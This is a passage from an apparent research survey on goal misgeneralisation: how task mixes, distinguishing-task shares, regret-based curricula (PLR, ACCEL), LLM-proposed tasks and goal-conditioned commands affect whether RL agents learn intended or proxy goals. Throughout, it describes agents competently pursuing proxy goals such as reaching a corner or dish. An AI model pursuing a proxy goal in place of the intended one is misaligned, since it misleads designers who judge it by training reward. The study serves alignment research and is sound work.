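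The similarity between two tasks is also not fixed. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) points out that it depends heavily on how the model is parametrised and on the current values of its parameters. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) shows that even tasks with nearly the same solution can help or harm each other, depending on their data.

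Learning a task can also overwrite what was learned from a similar one, which seems to conflict with how early values persisted in the mazes. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues had people and simple networks learn where six plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. The winter position was always a fixed angle from the summer one. The learners then studied six new plants, for which the angle was the same, 30° different or 180° different. With a 30° change, the networks did well on the new plants almost at once but then applied the new angle to the old plants too. With a 180° change, they learned more slowly and kept the old rule. People showed the same trade-off on average, although some reused rules much more than others.

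The difference probably lies in what the later task requires. A network that reuses its old rule for a slightly different angle has to change the rule, and so loses the original. An agent that goes from red crosses to red rings can keep its preference for crosses and still earn full reward. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of tasks that a single solution fits. They proved that worst-case forgetting after one pass through both tasks is greatest when the tasks are moderately similar, and that identical or completely unrelated tasks cause none. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* likewise reports interference in a network when the dimensions of two tasks were similar but not identical.

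All these measures concern performance, so they can hide a problem with goals. Suppose designers want an agent to seek crosses in some tasks and rings in others. Training it on a red cross helps it reach a red ring, which looks like a benefit, but the improvement comes from the proxy goal of seeking red objects. A designer who finds that two tasks help each other should also check which shared feature is responsible.

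### Training several goals at once

Brown and Young's model can be extended to joint mixes, but what follows is a calculation from the model, not an experimental result.

Suppose an agent trains on n red objects of different shapes, with one object in each maze and an equal share of training for each. As before, red has a saliency of 1, each shape has a saliency of 2, the target value is 5, and all values start at 0. Each maze changes the value of one shape, but every maze changes the value of red. By the time a shape has gained 4 units of value, red has gained n units. The two must add up to 5, so

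$$V_{\text{red}}=\frac{5n}{n+4},\qquad V_{\text{shape}}=\frac{20}{n+4}$$

The table's last column gives the probability that the agent prefers a red object of a new shape to a blue object of a trained shape, assuming the agent places no value on blue or the new shape.

| Red objects in the mix | Red | Each shape | Prefers the red object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 16% |
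| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 8 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 84% |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 95% |

Colour overtakes shape when the training mix has more than four objects. In general, the threshold number of objects is the square of the ratio between the two features' saliencies. With the fitted feature strengths, colour would overtake shape with far fewer objects. If we ignore the effects of one feature on another, red would account for about a third of a red cross's value after training on that object alone, and about 55% after training on it together with a red ring.

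Every maze in these mixes contains a single object and rewards the agent for reaching it, so no task penalises the agent for pursuing shapes. An agent that seeks red objects and an agent that seeks any of the trained shapes both earn full reward, however many shapes there are. The composition of the mix affects which goal the agent favours but rules out neither. Varying the shapes should help if the designers want the agent to seek red objects, but if they want it to seek the shapes, giving every object the same colour should make that goal less likely, and adding more red shapes should make it less likely still.

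If the agent trained on the same objects in sequence, red would be worth 2.95 after four red objects instead of 2.5, and the shapes would be worth 4, 3.2, 2.56 and 2.05 in the order of training. Repeating the sequence should bring these values closer to those from joint training. Evron and colleagues proved that a linear model trained on two compatible tasks in alternation approaches the smallest solution that fits both. Each of their stages has the same mathematical form as a stage in Brown and Young's model. In the example with the red cross and the red ring, each further stage reduces the remaining error to a fifth of its previous size, and the values approach the joint training values of 1.67 for red and 3.33 for each shape. Convergence is slower when the tasks are more similar.

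Evron and colleagues also proved that when tasks arrive in random order, as they do in many training mixes, expected forgetting falls towards zero as training continues. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) develops this result, using the expected training loss across all tasks to bound forgetting. These proofs assume that one solution fits every task, which may not be true of a mix with conflicting rewards.

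Experiments with ordinary networks give some support to the idea that joint training strengthens shared features. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, compared training on two tasks together with training on one and then the other. They analysed joint training by looking for the solution with the smallest weights, which minimises

$$2\sum_d\sqrt{a_d^{2}+b_d^{2}}$$

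where a_d and b_d measure how much each task relies on feature d. If each task needs one feature with a strength of 1, using the same feature for both costs 2√2, or about 2.8, while using two separate features costs 4. Joint training therefore favours features that serve both tasks.

Sequential training also favoured shared features, and more strongly in the simplest networks Lippl and Lindsey studied, as in the calculation above. The comparison with joint training was less clear in networks with nonlinear units. When the two tasks relied on features that were similar but not identical, sequential training could still use the similarity, while joint training did so only when data for the main task were scarce. Lippl and Lindsey measured how well the networks predicted new examples, where each input has a correct answer, so their results support the proposed mechanism but do not show which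 goal an agent would pursue.

Zhu and colleagues found that even the effect of mixing subjects on competence depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy relative to the original model by 24.9% when they trained on the four subjects in turn and by 12.6% when they mixed them. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 23.1% when they trained on the subjects in turn and rose by 7.4% when they mixed them. Results from sequential training may therefore be a poor guide to results from joint training, and vice versa.

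Nobody appears to have trained maze agents on several goal objects at once and then measured their preferences between features. Researchers could do this in Brown and Young's maze by training agents on one, two, three or four red shapes together, keeping the total amount of training constant. They could then give each agent a choice between a red object of a new shape and a blue object of a trained shape. If the model is right, agents trained on more shapes should choose the red object more often.

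## How many distinguishing tasks are enough, and how to find more

Designers who suspect a proxy goal can add distinguishing tasks to the training mix. Pursuing the proxy goal in these tasks can reduce reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a few distinguishing tasks may not be enough, and measure how large their share of the mix, α, has to be in three small mazes. They also test a way to find distinguishing tasks automatically when nobody knows the proxy goal. All of their mixes have a single reward.

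### Why a small share can fail

Suppose that returns under the intended goal R always lie between 0 and 1, and let π′ be a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. In a non-distinguishing task, π′ earns the best possible return. In a distinguishing task, it loses at most 1, because no policy can earn more than 1 or less than 0. Distinguishing tasks make up a fraction α of training, so

$$\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\text{train})-V^{R}(\pi';\text{train})\;\le\;(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1=\alpha$$

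where V^R(π; train) is the average return of policy π over the training mix. Real training rarely finds the very best policy. If it may stop at any policy within ε of the best average, and α is at most ε, then it may stop at π′.

The loss after training can be much larger. If a share β of the tasks the agent faces in deployment are distinguishing tasks, and π′ loses more than C on each of them, then its average loss is more than βC.

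For example, if α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance of 0.02, but more than 0.5 in use. If the best policy averages 0.95 in both settings, π′ averages at least 0.94 in training and less than 0.45 in use.

Like the proof by Friedl and colleagues, this result shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, not that it is likely. Many other policies are within 0.02 of the best, including ones that pursue the intended goal. A mix can still be unsafe when α exceeds ε. A policy that loses 0.6 in each distinguishing task loses only 0.6α in training, so it stays within the tolerance until α passes about 3.3%. Nobody knows ε in advance because it depends on the learner, the tasks and the length of training, so designers have to find the necessary share of distinguishing tasks by experiment.

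### Thresholds in four games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13 × 13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the maze described earlier, the cheese is in the top-left corner in every non-distinguishing task. In Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. The cheese usually lies on the dish, so "reach the dish" is a proxy goal. In Keys and Chests, only opening chests earns reward. Most training tasks have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The distinguishing tasks have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

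They trained agents with distinguishing shares from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%, and tested each on 256 distinguishing tasks. Ordinary training, which draws tasks at random from a fixed mix, produced these results, shown with those of Langosco and colleagues for CoinRun:

| Game | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the corner | about 10% |
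| Keys and Chests | collect keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the dish | 1% |
| CoinRun | reach the right-hand end | 2% |

Below these shares, the agents in the three mazes competently pursued the proxy goal instead. The 2% figure for CoinRun is an upper limit, since Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share except zero. They describe the result as a great improvement and found that placing coins randomly more often helped further, so 2% may not have removed the failure completely.

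A large number of distinguishing tasks does not make up for a small share. Each agent in Cheese in the Corner trained for 200 million steps, in rounds of 256 mazes with 128 steps each, or about 1.6 million mazes in total. When 1% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, the agent trained on roughly 16,000 of them, but only two or three per round, and ordinary training still failed.

Longer training helps a little, as the theorem would suggest if more training reduces ε. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing tasks made up 0.1% of training, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising as Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained them beyond 200 million steps. At smaller shares, agents trained for 1,500 million steps still did worse than those trained for 200 million with most of the regret-based methods described below.

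The threshold also depends on how salient the proxy goal is. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish easier to learn by marking it in six grids and the cheese in only one. When they marked the dish in one grid too, ordinary training was fairly robust even with a very small share of distinguishing tasks. The extra grids made ordinary training significantly more likely to fail. A share that works against one proxy goal may therefore be too small against another that is easier to learn.

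How the distinguishing tasks differ from the rest also matters. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese placed at random within a region at the top right, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16. In a 5 × 5 region where every square is equally likely, the cheese is away from the exact corner 96% of the time. Yet the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, probably because varying the cheese's position within a region only rules out the goal of reaching one particular square. An agent that goes to the top right and then looks for cheese still does well on every training task. So even when most training tasks distinguish the intended goal from one proxy, very few may distinguish it from a closely related proxy.

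### Share of episodes and influence on learning

Two mixes with the same α can still give distinguishing tasks very different amounts of influence. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning adds up the adjustments that the different tasks call for. If designers multiply the reward or the loss on every distinguishing task by k, those adjustments grow by the same factor, as though the distinguishing share were

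$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k\alpha}{1-\alpha+k\alpha}$$

If distinguishing tasks make up α = 1% of the training set and each is weighted k = 11 times as heavily as other tasks, their effective share is 10%. Upweighting takes less work than collecting more tasks, but it adds no variety and makes each round of training depend heavily on two or three mazes. It also requires designers to know which tasks are distinguishing.

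Differences in reward scale can have the same effect by accident. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) points out that a task affects learning more when its returns are larger. Limiting the size of individual rewards does not fully solve this, because returns also depend on how often rewards arrive. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each task's returns and uses them to put all tasks on the same scale. According to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this significantly improved agents trained on a collection of three-dimensional games. PopArt evens out the rewards in a joint mix, but it would not give more weight to rare mazes in a single-reward mix, where all mazes share one scale.

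Difficulty matters too, and it matters most in methods that compare several attempts at the same task. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the prompt has no effect on the model. Suppose the model produces eight answers, each correct with probability p. The chance that all eight get the same score is

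$$p^{8}+(1-p)^{8}$$

With eight attempts per prompt, the chance that all succeed or all fail is 0.8% when the success rate p is 0.5, but 85% when p is 0.02. If two tasks with these success rates have equal shares of the prompts, the easier one supplies nearly seven times as many useful prompts, meaning those with both successes and failures. *MCPO* (2026) also finds that GRPO gives a prompt the most weight at a success rate of 50% and none at 0% or 100%.

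This could be a particular problem for distinguishing tasks. An agent that always pursues the proxy goal may fail every attempt at them, and under GRPO it would then learn nothing from them. The maze agents are trained with a different algorithm, but they too must sometimes reach the cheese when it is away from the corner before the reward can reinforce doing so. The more firmly an agent has learned the proxy goal, the less often this will happen.

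Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, correct for this by filling each batch so that each task has its intended share of the prompts that affect the model. They also shift weight towards tasks on which the model scores badly or has stopped improving. In a mix of reasoning tasks, their method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard GRPO. They measured competence, so the result shows that a task's influence can be corrected, but not how the correction would affect a model's goals.

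Even this correction may not equalise influence. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming, mathematics, a number puzzle and financial questions, sampling each with equal probability. In one model, the squared size of the gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics, although programming was among the tasks that improved least. In a mix of three mathematics datasets, the squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others. Differences in reward, text length or how far scores departed from the average did not explain the gaps. Designers who want to know how much a group of tasks influences training therefore have to measure it.

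### Finding the tasks without knowing the proxy

Designers cannot give distinguishing tasks more weight without knowing which tasks they are. Training on whichever tasks bring the lowest return should select them, since an agent with the wrong goal will do badly on them, but it will also select impossible tasks, where the agent will do equally badly. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, mazes with no route to the cheese made up about 80% of the selected tasks in most of the mixes. In the original mix, they made up about 18% of mazes with the cheese in the corner and 7% of the others. The agents did not even learn to reach cheese in the corner.

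Regret avoids this problem because it compares the agent's return with the best achievable return on the same task. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* explains that regret is low when a task is too easy or impossible. A mouse that always goes to the corner has low regret if the cheese is there and high regret if the cheese is somewhere else within reach. Searching for high regret can therefore find distinguishing tasks even if nobody has thought of the proxy goal.

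Let G(π; c) be the regret of policy π in task c:

$$G(\pi;c)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';c)-V^{R}(\pi;c)$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any task is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{c}\;G(\pi;c)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this minimum loses at most ε on average in any test mix. The proof has three steps:

1. The agent can see which task it is in, so a single policy can behave optimally in every task. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the minimum is 0.
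2. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every task.
3. An average of numbers that are all at most ε is also at most ε, whatever the shares of the tasks.

With ε = 0.02, as in the earlier example, the loss in use is at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.5. The bound does not depend on the distinguishing share α, because the worst case gets full weight however rare it is in the original mix. Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal on every possible mix must be within ε of the minimax solution.

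The guarantee covers only tasks that the search can reach. It also assumes that the search finds the task with the highest regret. If the search instead finds a task whose regret is within η of the highest, the bound grows to ε + η.

The first step can fail if the agent cannot see everything relevant. Suppose some tasks have two doors with cheese behind one of them, and nothing shows which. The agent can do no better than pick at random, which gives an average regret of 0.5. The search can always find a regret of 0.5 in these tasks, so reducing the agent's regret below 0.5 in ordinary mazes does not improve the minimax objective. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, noting that once the agent reaches the minimax regret bound on every task, the search picks only tasks on which regret can't be reduced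 further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think a refined objective like the one Beukman and colleagues propose can deal with this problem.

### How the search works

The theorem describes a kind of policy, and actual training methods only approximate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them. Robust prioritised level replay, or PLR⊥, comes from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. It keeps a store of tasks with high estimated regret and alternates at random between two kinds of round:

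- In a search round, it draws new tasks from the training mix and runs the agent on them without updating it. It estimates the agent's regret on each task and stores those with the highest estimates.
- In a training round, it draws tasks from the store, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates.

The store in the maze experiments held 4,096 tasks, and about one round in three was a training round. Tasks with higher estimated regret are more likely to be drawn. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes a second term in the sampling probability that favours tasks with old estimates, which may be out of date because the agent has changed.

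Training on the new random tasks as well would pull the agent back towards a good average at the expense of the worst case. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a fraction p of training uses stored tasks and the rest uses random ones, the agent's worst regret at equilibrium is within 2(1 − p) of the minimum when returns lie between 0 and 1. This bound falls from 1 at p = 0.5, where it is uninformative, to 0 at p = 1.

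The other method, ACCEL, comes from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022). After training on a stored task, it makes a few random changes to that task, estimates the agent's regret on the new version and stores it if the estimate is high. This relies on similar tasks having similar regret. In the maze experiments, ACCEL made 12 small changes at a time, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out changes that would turn a non-distinguishing task into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could make new distinguishing tasks only from those it had already found.

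Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return. One version used the highest return the agent had earned on the task. Another computed the best return exactly, by finding the shortest path to the cheese in Cheese in the Corner and by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in Keys and Chests. Few real problems allow such a calculation, so the exact version shows what a better estimate could achieve.

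In most cases the search chose distinguishing tasks far more often than they occurred in the original mix, and the agents learned the intended goal at shares where ordinary training failed. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods succeeded at 1% with either estimate of regret. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. PLR⊥ with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. These methods took nearly twice as long as ordinary training because the search rounds use extra episodes.

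Very small shares are hard for PLR⊥ because it sees too few distinguishing mazes to fill its store. In a run with 200 million training steps, it examines about 3 million new mazes. At a share of 0.001%, only about 31 of them are distinguishing, and the store has room for 4,096. ACCEL can fill the store with altered copies of those few.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. It estimates the best achievable return using the returns the agent has achieved so far. Because the distinguishing tasks had few chests, the agent seldom earned a high return on them by chance, so the estimate was often too low. ACCEL then made copies of the wrong tasks, and the misleading estimates did more harm than in PLR⊥.

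The following mazes illustrate the problem. In each, the mouse heads for the corner, and the cheese is worth 1 with no discounting. Estimated regret is the mouse's best result so far minus its average result.

| Maze | Success rate | True regret | Estimated regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheese in the corner, easy route | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cheese in the corner, difficult route | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
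| cheese elsewhere, sometimes reached by accident | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| cheese elsewhere, never reached | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no route to the cheese | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is correct in every row except the fourth, where the mouse's goal hurts its performance most. The estimate is the same for a maze where the mouse never reaches the cheese as for one where the cheese is unreachable. The method works in simple mazes because a mouse that is still exploring sometimes finds the cheese by chance. This is much less likely in a task that requires a long sequence of correct actions.

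Other common estimates have different faults. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two that rely on the critic's predictions of future reward, using 2,500 tasks in a robot navigation game. One did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a task, and the other correlated only weakly, so agents did much of their training on tasks they had already mastered. True regret worked well where Rutherford and colleagues could compute it, so they attribute the problem to the estimates rather than the theory. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging tasks and that the problem gets worse in larger environments, and it introduced an estimate that did better.

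Rutherford and colleagues instead choose tasks by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest for tasks the agent solves half the time. It is easy to measure, and in their experiments it produced more capable agents than PLR and ACCEL did. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses it, because exact regret is intractable in complex environments.

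But learnability may be a poor way to find tasks that expose a wrong goal. In the table, the difficult route to the corner scores higher on learnability than both mazes in which the mouse pursues the wrong goal. Extra practice on that route would make the mouse better at reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in relation to goal misgeneralisation. It would be easy to make a direct comparison in their mazes, since they already have the exact regret of every task.

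Regret also depends on reward scale, which matters in a joint mix. Suppose the maximum reward is 100 on one task and 1 on another. An agent that falls 2% short on the first task has a regret of 2, which is more than it could have on the second even if it pursued entirely the wrong goal. Designers would have to put the rewards on a common scale before comparing regret across tasks. All the evidence that regret-based selection prevents goal misgeneralisation comes from single-reward mixes, where this problem does not arise.

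### Whether the tasks exist and the reward is right

When α is zero, PLR⊥ has no distinguishing tasks to find. ACCEL has the same problem if its changes to tasks cannot create distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried a version of ACCEL that could also move the cheese to a random square. With either estimate of regret, this version filled its store with distinguishing tasks even when the original mix had none.

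This version still depends on the designers deciding to let the position of the cheese vary, though they don't have to guess that the agent will learn to go to the corner. If they had treated the cheese's position in the corner as part of the maze itself, no amount of searching would have helped. The list of features that stay constant throughout a mix, which helps in finding rival goals, also shows what the generator should be able to change.

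In a maze, designers can easily create distinguishing tasks by moving the cheese. Other settings may require a realistic simulator or a learned model of the environment, and some situations are too dangerous or too poorly understood to reproduce. If designers can't create any distinguishing tasks before deployment, regret-based training offers no protection. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a different approach, in which the agent recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

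The method also relies on the reward being correct in distinguishing tasks. This is a strong assumption because these tasks are often unusual cases that nobody considered when writing the reward. Regret-based selection could even make rare errors worse. If a bug rewarded the mouse for reaching the dish instead of the cheese in one maze in a thousand, a mouse that correctly went to the cheese would appear to have very high regret in those mazes, so the search would store them and train on them repeatedly. Ordinary training would leave them at 0.1% of the mix, where they might do little harm. A sensible precaution would be for a person to check the reward on a small sample of the tasks that the search selects most often.

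### Asking a language model for failure cases

A language model can also suggest what the training tasks leave out. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tested this with a maze agent whose cheese was always in a region at the top right. The researchers varied the width of the region from 1 to 10. Two-thirds of the way through training, they paused, gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the set-up and samples from 300 of the agent's episodes, and asked how the agent's goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location, and it suggested moving the cheese.

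This result is useful, but the test was easy. The model was prompted to look for this kind of failure, and its training data may have included descriptions of the original maze experiment. The model also suggested other possible flaws, which Nait El Barj and Sautory did not pursue. A designer with a new problem would have to work out which suggestions mattered.

Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that the reward would not be available with the cheese in new places, which ruled out simply training the agent there. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese at random positions, collected 158 episodes and had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of them. It tended to favour the second episode, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They used these answers to train a reward model, a network that predicts which behaviour the language model would favour. They then finished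 training the agent in the original mazes with this new reward.

Performance in mazes with randomly placed cheese improved for seven of the ten region sizes and was unchanged for the other three. It improved most at a width of 4. It did not improve at a width of 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. This is expected from the definition of a distinguishing task. The new reward may have penalised going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but the agent never trained in such a maze, so the better feedback could not correct its goal.

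Later systems let language models change the training tasks. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a model adjusts the settings of an environment generator for the next stage of training, based on the failures it has observed. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a system called SPADE, in which a language model writes whole environments. SPADE favours environments where the learner does much better with hints than without them. This gap resembles regret, with the hinted attempt as an estimate of the best achievable return. It might help when the agent never succeeds on its own, provided the hints lead it to the intended goal. *Frontier Learning* itself uses regret to choose the settings of the problem generator that produces a language model's next exercises, rather than having a model write them.

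How designers filter proposed tasks also matters. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *GRADUS* that many systems keep only the tasks that a model solves immediately, which biases training towards easier behaviour. Such a filter could also remove the most useful distinguishing tasks, because a model with the wrong goal would fail them. Ping and colleagues instead run the proposed tasks and solutions in the environment, and use the results to decide whether the task or the solution needs correcting. They also look for combinations of outcomes that the existing tasks don't cover. With these tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 59% to 89% on a test of following rules, such as an airline's booking and refund policies, while using tools.

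These newer systems are designed to make models more capable, and their success rates do not show which goals the models have learned. They could, however, supply the varied tasks that regret-based methods need. One informative experiment would be to give a language model a task mix without disclosing its proxy goal, have the model propose new tasks, and measure what share of them distinguish the proxy from the intended goal and which goal an agent learns from them.

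## What changes when the agent is told which task to do

Most of the agents described so far had to work out what to pursue from rewards alone, but designers of a joint mix can also tell the agent which task to do. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, z), chooses an action a based on the state s and a description z of the current task. The description can be a number that stands for the task, a picture of the desired outcome, a demonstration or a sentence. According to *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a workshop page from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, one practical advantage is that users can specify an outcome with a single observation instead of a mathematical reward function.

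A task description might clarify which goal is intended when the rewards don't. In CoinRun, for example, the training rewards fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end", but the command "get the coin" fits only the first. The command helps only if the agent learns in training to use it and connects the word "coin" to the right thing, and both depend on the mix of training tasks.

### How an agent can ignore or misread a command

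Suppose designers want one agent to obey two commands, "red" and "cross", in three of the rooms from the earlier example.

| Room | On the left | On the right | Correct choice for "red" | Correct choice for "cross" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | red cross | blue ring | left | left |
| T2 | red ring | blue cross | left | right |
| T4 | blue cross | red ring | right | left |

If the mix always pairs T2 with "red" and T4 with "cross", the correct choice is always left, so an agent that ignores the command and goes left earns full reward. The designers can prevent this by giving each command equally often in each room, because an agent that ignores the command is then right only half the time.

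This mix forces the agent to use the commands but doesn't determine what they mean. Every object in T2 and T4 is either a red ring or a blue cross, so the agent can treat "red" as "go to the ring" and "cross" as "go to the blue object" and still earn full reward. Adding T1 under both commands penalises both misreadings. T1 is therefore needed to teach the agent what the commands mean, even though it gives the agent no reason to use them, since both require the same choice there.

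When a command and a situation always occur together, a policy can learn to follow the situation instead of the command, as Xing and colleagues' robot policy did when it followed the camera viewpoint. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found a related pattern in transformer-based robot models, which withstood extreme changes to their instructions but coped badly with changes to what they observed. A policy that succeeds without a readable instruction may be inferring the task from the scene, and then it will probably do the wrong thing when the same scene comes with a different command.

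Many goal-conditioned methods weaken this link by relabelling past episodes. If an agent sent to the ring ends up at the cross, training can still use the episode as a good example of how to reach the cross. The same room then appears with several commands, with little extra work. This works only for goals that have a label, so it doesn't help with a rival goal that nobody thought to label.

A policy that learns from records of other people's decisions can also go wrong when the records omit factors that influenced those decisions. Suppose doctors gave a light treatment mainly to mildly ill patients, and the records don't show how ill each patient was. Most of these patients recovered, so a policy given the goal "recovery" may recommend the light treatment for everyone. In *Causality in Goal Conditioned RL*, Malenica and Murphy (2023) showed through theory and experiments that goal-conditioned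 algorithms can learn poor policies when the training data have certain causal structures. They consider this a particular problem in health care, where factors missing from the data often influence both decisions and outcomes.

### The case for natural language

Starace, who defined goal misgeneralisation as pursuing a task other than the one set, traces some of these failures to coarse descriptions. On this account, specifying a task is a form of communication. The designers have a notion N of what they want and convey it through an expression N_L in some language L. Starace measures the information in each by its entropy,

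$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which value X takes. An expression usually compresses the notion, so H(N_L) ≤ H(N). Some of the loss comes from the language itself, since a language without negation cannot express the absence of something. The rest comes from the speaker, who says "go to the block" and leaves out which muscles to move. When one expression fits several notions, the agent may settle on the wrong one.

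Starace treats rewards as one such language, and a poor one. A reward is a single number, which leaves little room for nuance, and designers often find it awkward to express what they want in that form. Sentences carry more information and combine familiar parts in new ways. For the same engineering effort, Starace therefore expects

$$H(N_{\text{reward}})<H(N_{\text{natural language}})\le H(N)$$

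Starace considered two other remedies. One is to intervene on the data to find out what causes what, but this becomes harder as researchers move towards learning from fixed datasets. The other is to make the training data more varied, but this may not break a correlation that the designers don't know about.

This source of ambiguity is real, but entropy is an unreliable measure of it. Suppose the notion is one of four equally likely objects (a red cross, a red ring, a blue cross or a blue ring), so H(N) is 2 bits. A command that gives only the colour has an entropy, H(N_L), of 1 bit and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the shape. If the designers choose at random between "red" and "crimson" for red objects, and between "blue" and "azure" for blue ones, there are four equally likely commands. H(N_L) rises to 2 bits, the same as H(N), but the agent still knows nothing about the shape. The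 relevant quantity is H(N | N_L), the uncertainty that remains once the agent has the command, which is 1 bit in both cases. Natural language has many synonyms, so its higher entropy does not show that it is less ambiguous.

CoinRun raises a more serious difficulty, because its reward function was already precise and the ambiguity came from the training tasks. Replacing the reward with the sentence "get the coin" would help only if the agent had already learned what "coin" means elsewhere. An agent that learned the word from the same tasks could take it to mean "the right-hand end", just as the agent in the three rooms could take "red" to mean "ring".

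The case for natural language therefore rests mostly on pretrained language models, which have learned about coins from text unrelated to the game. Starace cites recent progress in language processing as a reason for the approach. But the policy still has to learn from the training mix how to connect the word to what it sees. The robot policies that were told to put a spoon on a towel picked up a coke can instead, even though the instruction was unambiguous.

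Ordinary instructions can also be ambiguous, as when a teacher describes an object by its features and asks for "the red one" when there are two red objects. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* examines two remedies for this kind of ambiguity, both from cognitive science, using an artificial teacher and learner. In pedagogy, the teacher picks the instruction least open to misunderstanding, such as "the cross". In pragmatism, the learner uses what it has inferred about the teacher's preferences to work out which object the teacher means.

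Starace developed the approach in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. Its code builds on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, and its demonstrations include the commands "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb". An agent that goes to a key on command is evidence for the hypothesis only if its training tasks tied the key to some other feature, such as a particular corner, and an otherwise identical agent with a coarser description followed that feature instead. A fair comparison would be to train three groups of agents on the same tasks, the first with a numerical label, the second with words learned from scratch and the third with sentences encoded by a pretrained language model, and then move the key. If only the third group went to the key, the benefit would come from prior knowledge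 of the words. If the second group also went to it, the form of the description would matter in itself.

### Goals that no command names

Designers can describe only the goals they have thought of. Dorn and colleagues' agents pursued a mixture of goals when an input could name only some of them. The researchers propose the idea of implicit goal conditioning, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, much as a command would.

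One way to make this idea precise is to write the agent's policy as a weighted mixture:

$$\pi(a\mid s,z)\approx\sum_g w_g(s,z)\,\pi_g(a\mid s)$$

Here π_g is a policy that pursues goal g, and w_g is the weight on that goal. The weights add up to 1. If the description works perfectly, the goal it names has a weight of 1 in every state. In implicit conditioning, the weights also depend on the state s, so the surroundings can change the goal while the command stays the same.

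An overall preference score can hide how an agent chooses between goals. Suppose an agent reaches the coin first in half of its test tasks and the far wall first in the other half. It may be choosing at random, or it may go to the coin first whenever the coin is within five squares and to the wall first otherwise. The second agent would be predictable, and in an environment with smaller rooms it would look as though it had learned to seek coins. Testers can tell the two apart by changing one feature at a time while holding the command and everything else constant.

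The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied provides some independent support for implicit conditioning, because it was more likely to pursue the cheese when the cheese was visibly close. That agent received no command, but Dorn and colleagues suggest that a similar effect persists when designers can specify part of what they want. Their work is an early exploration, presented at a workshop that invited two-page reports or five-minute videos. They say they aim to find out which features select which goal.

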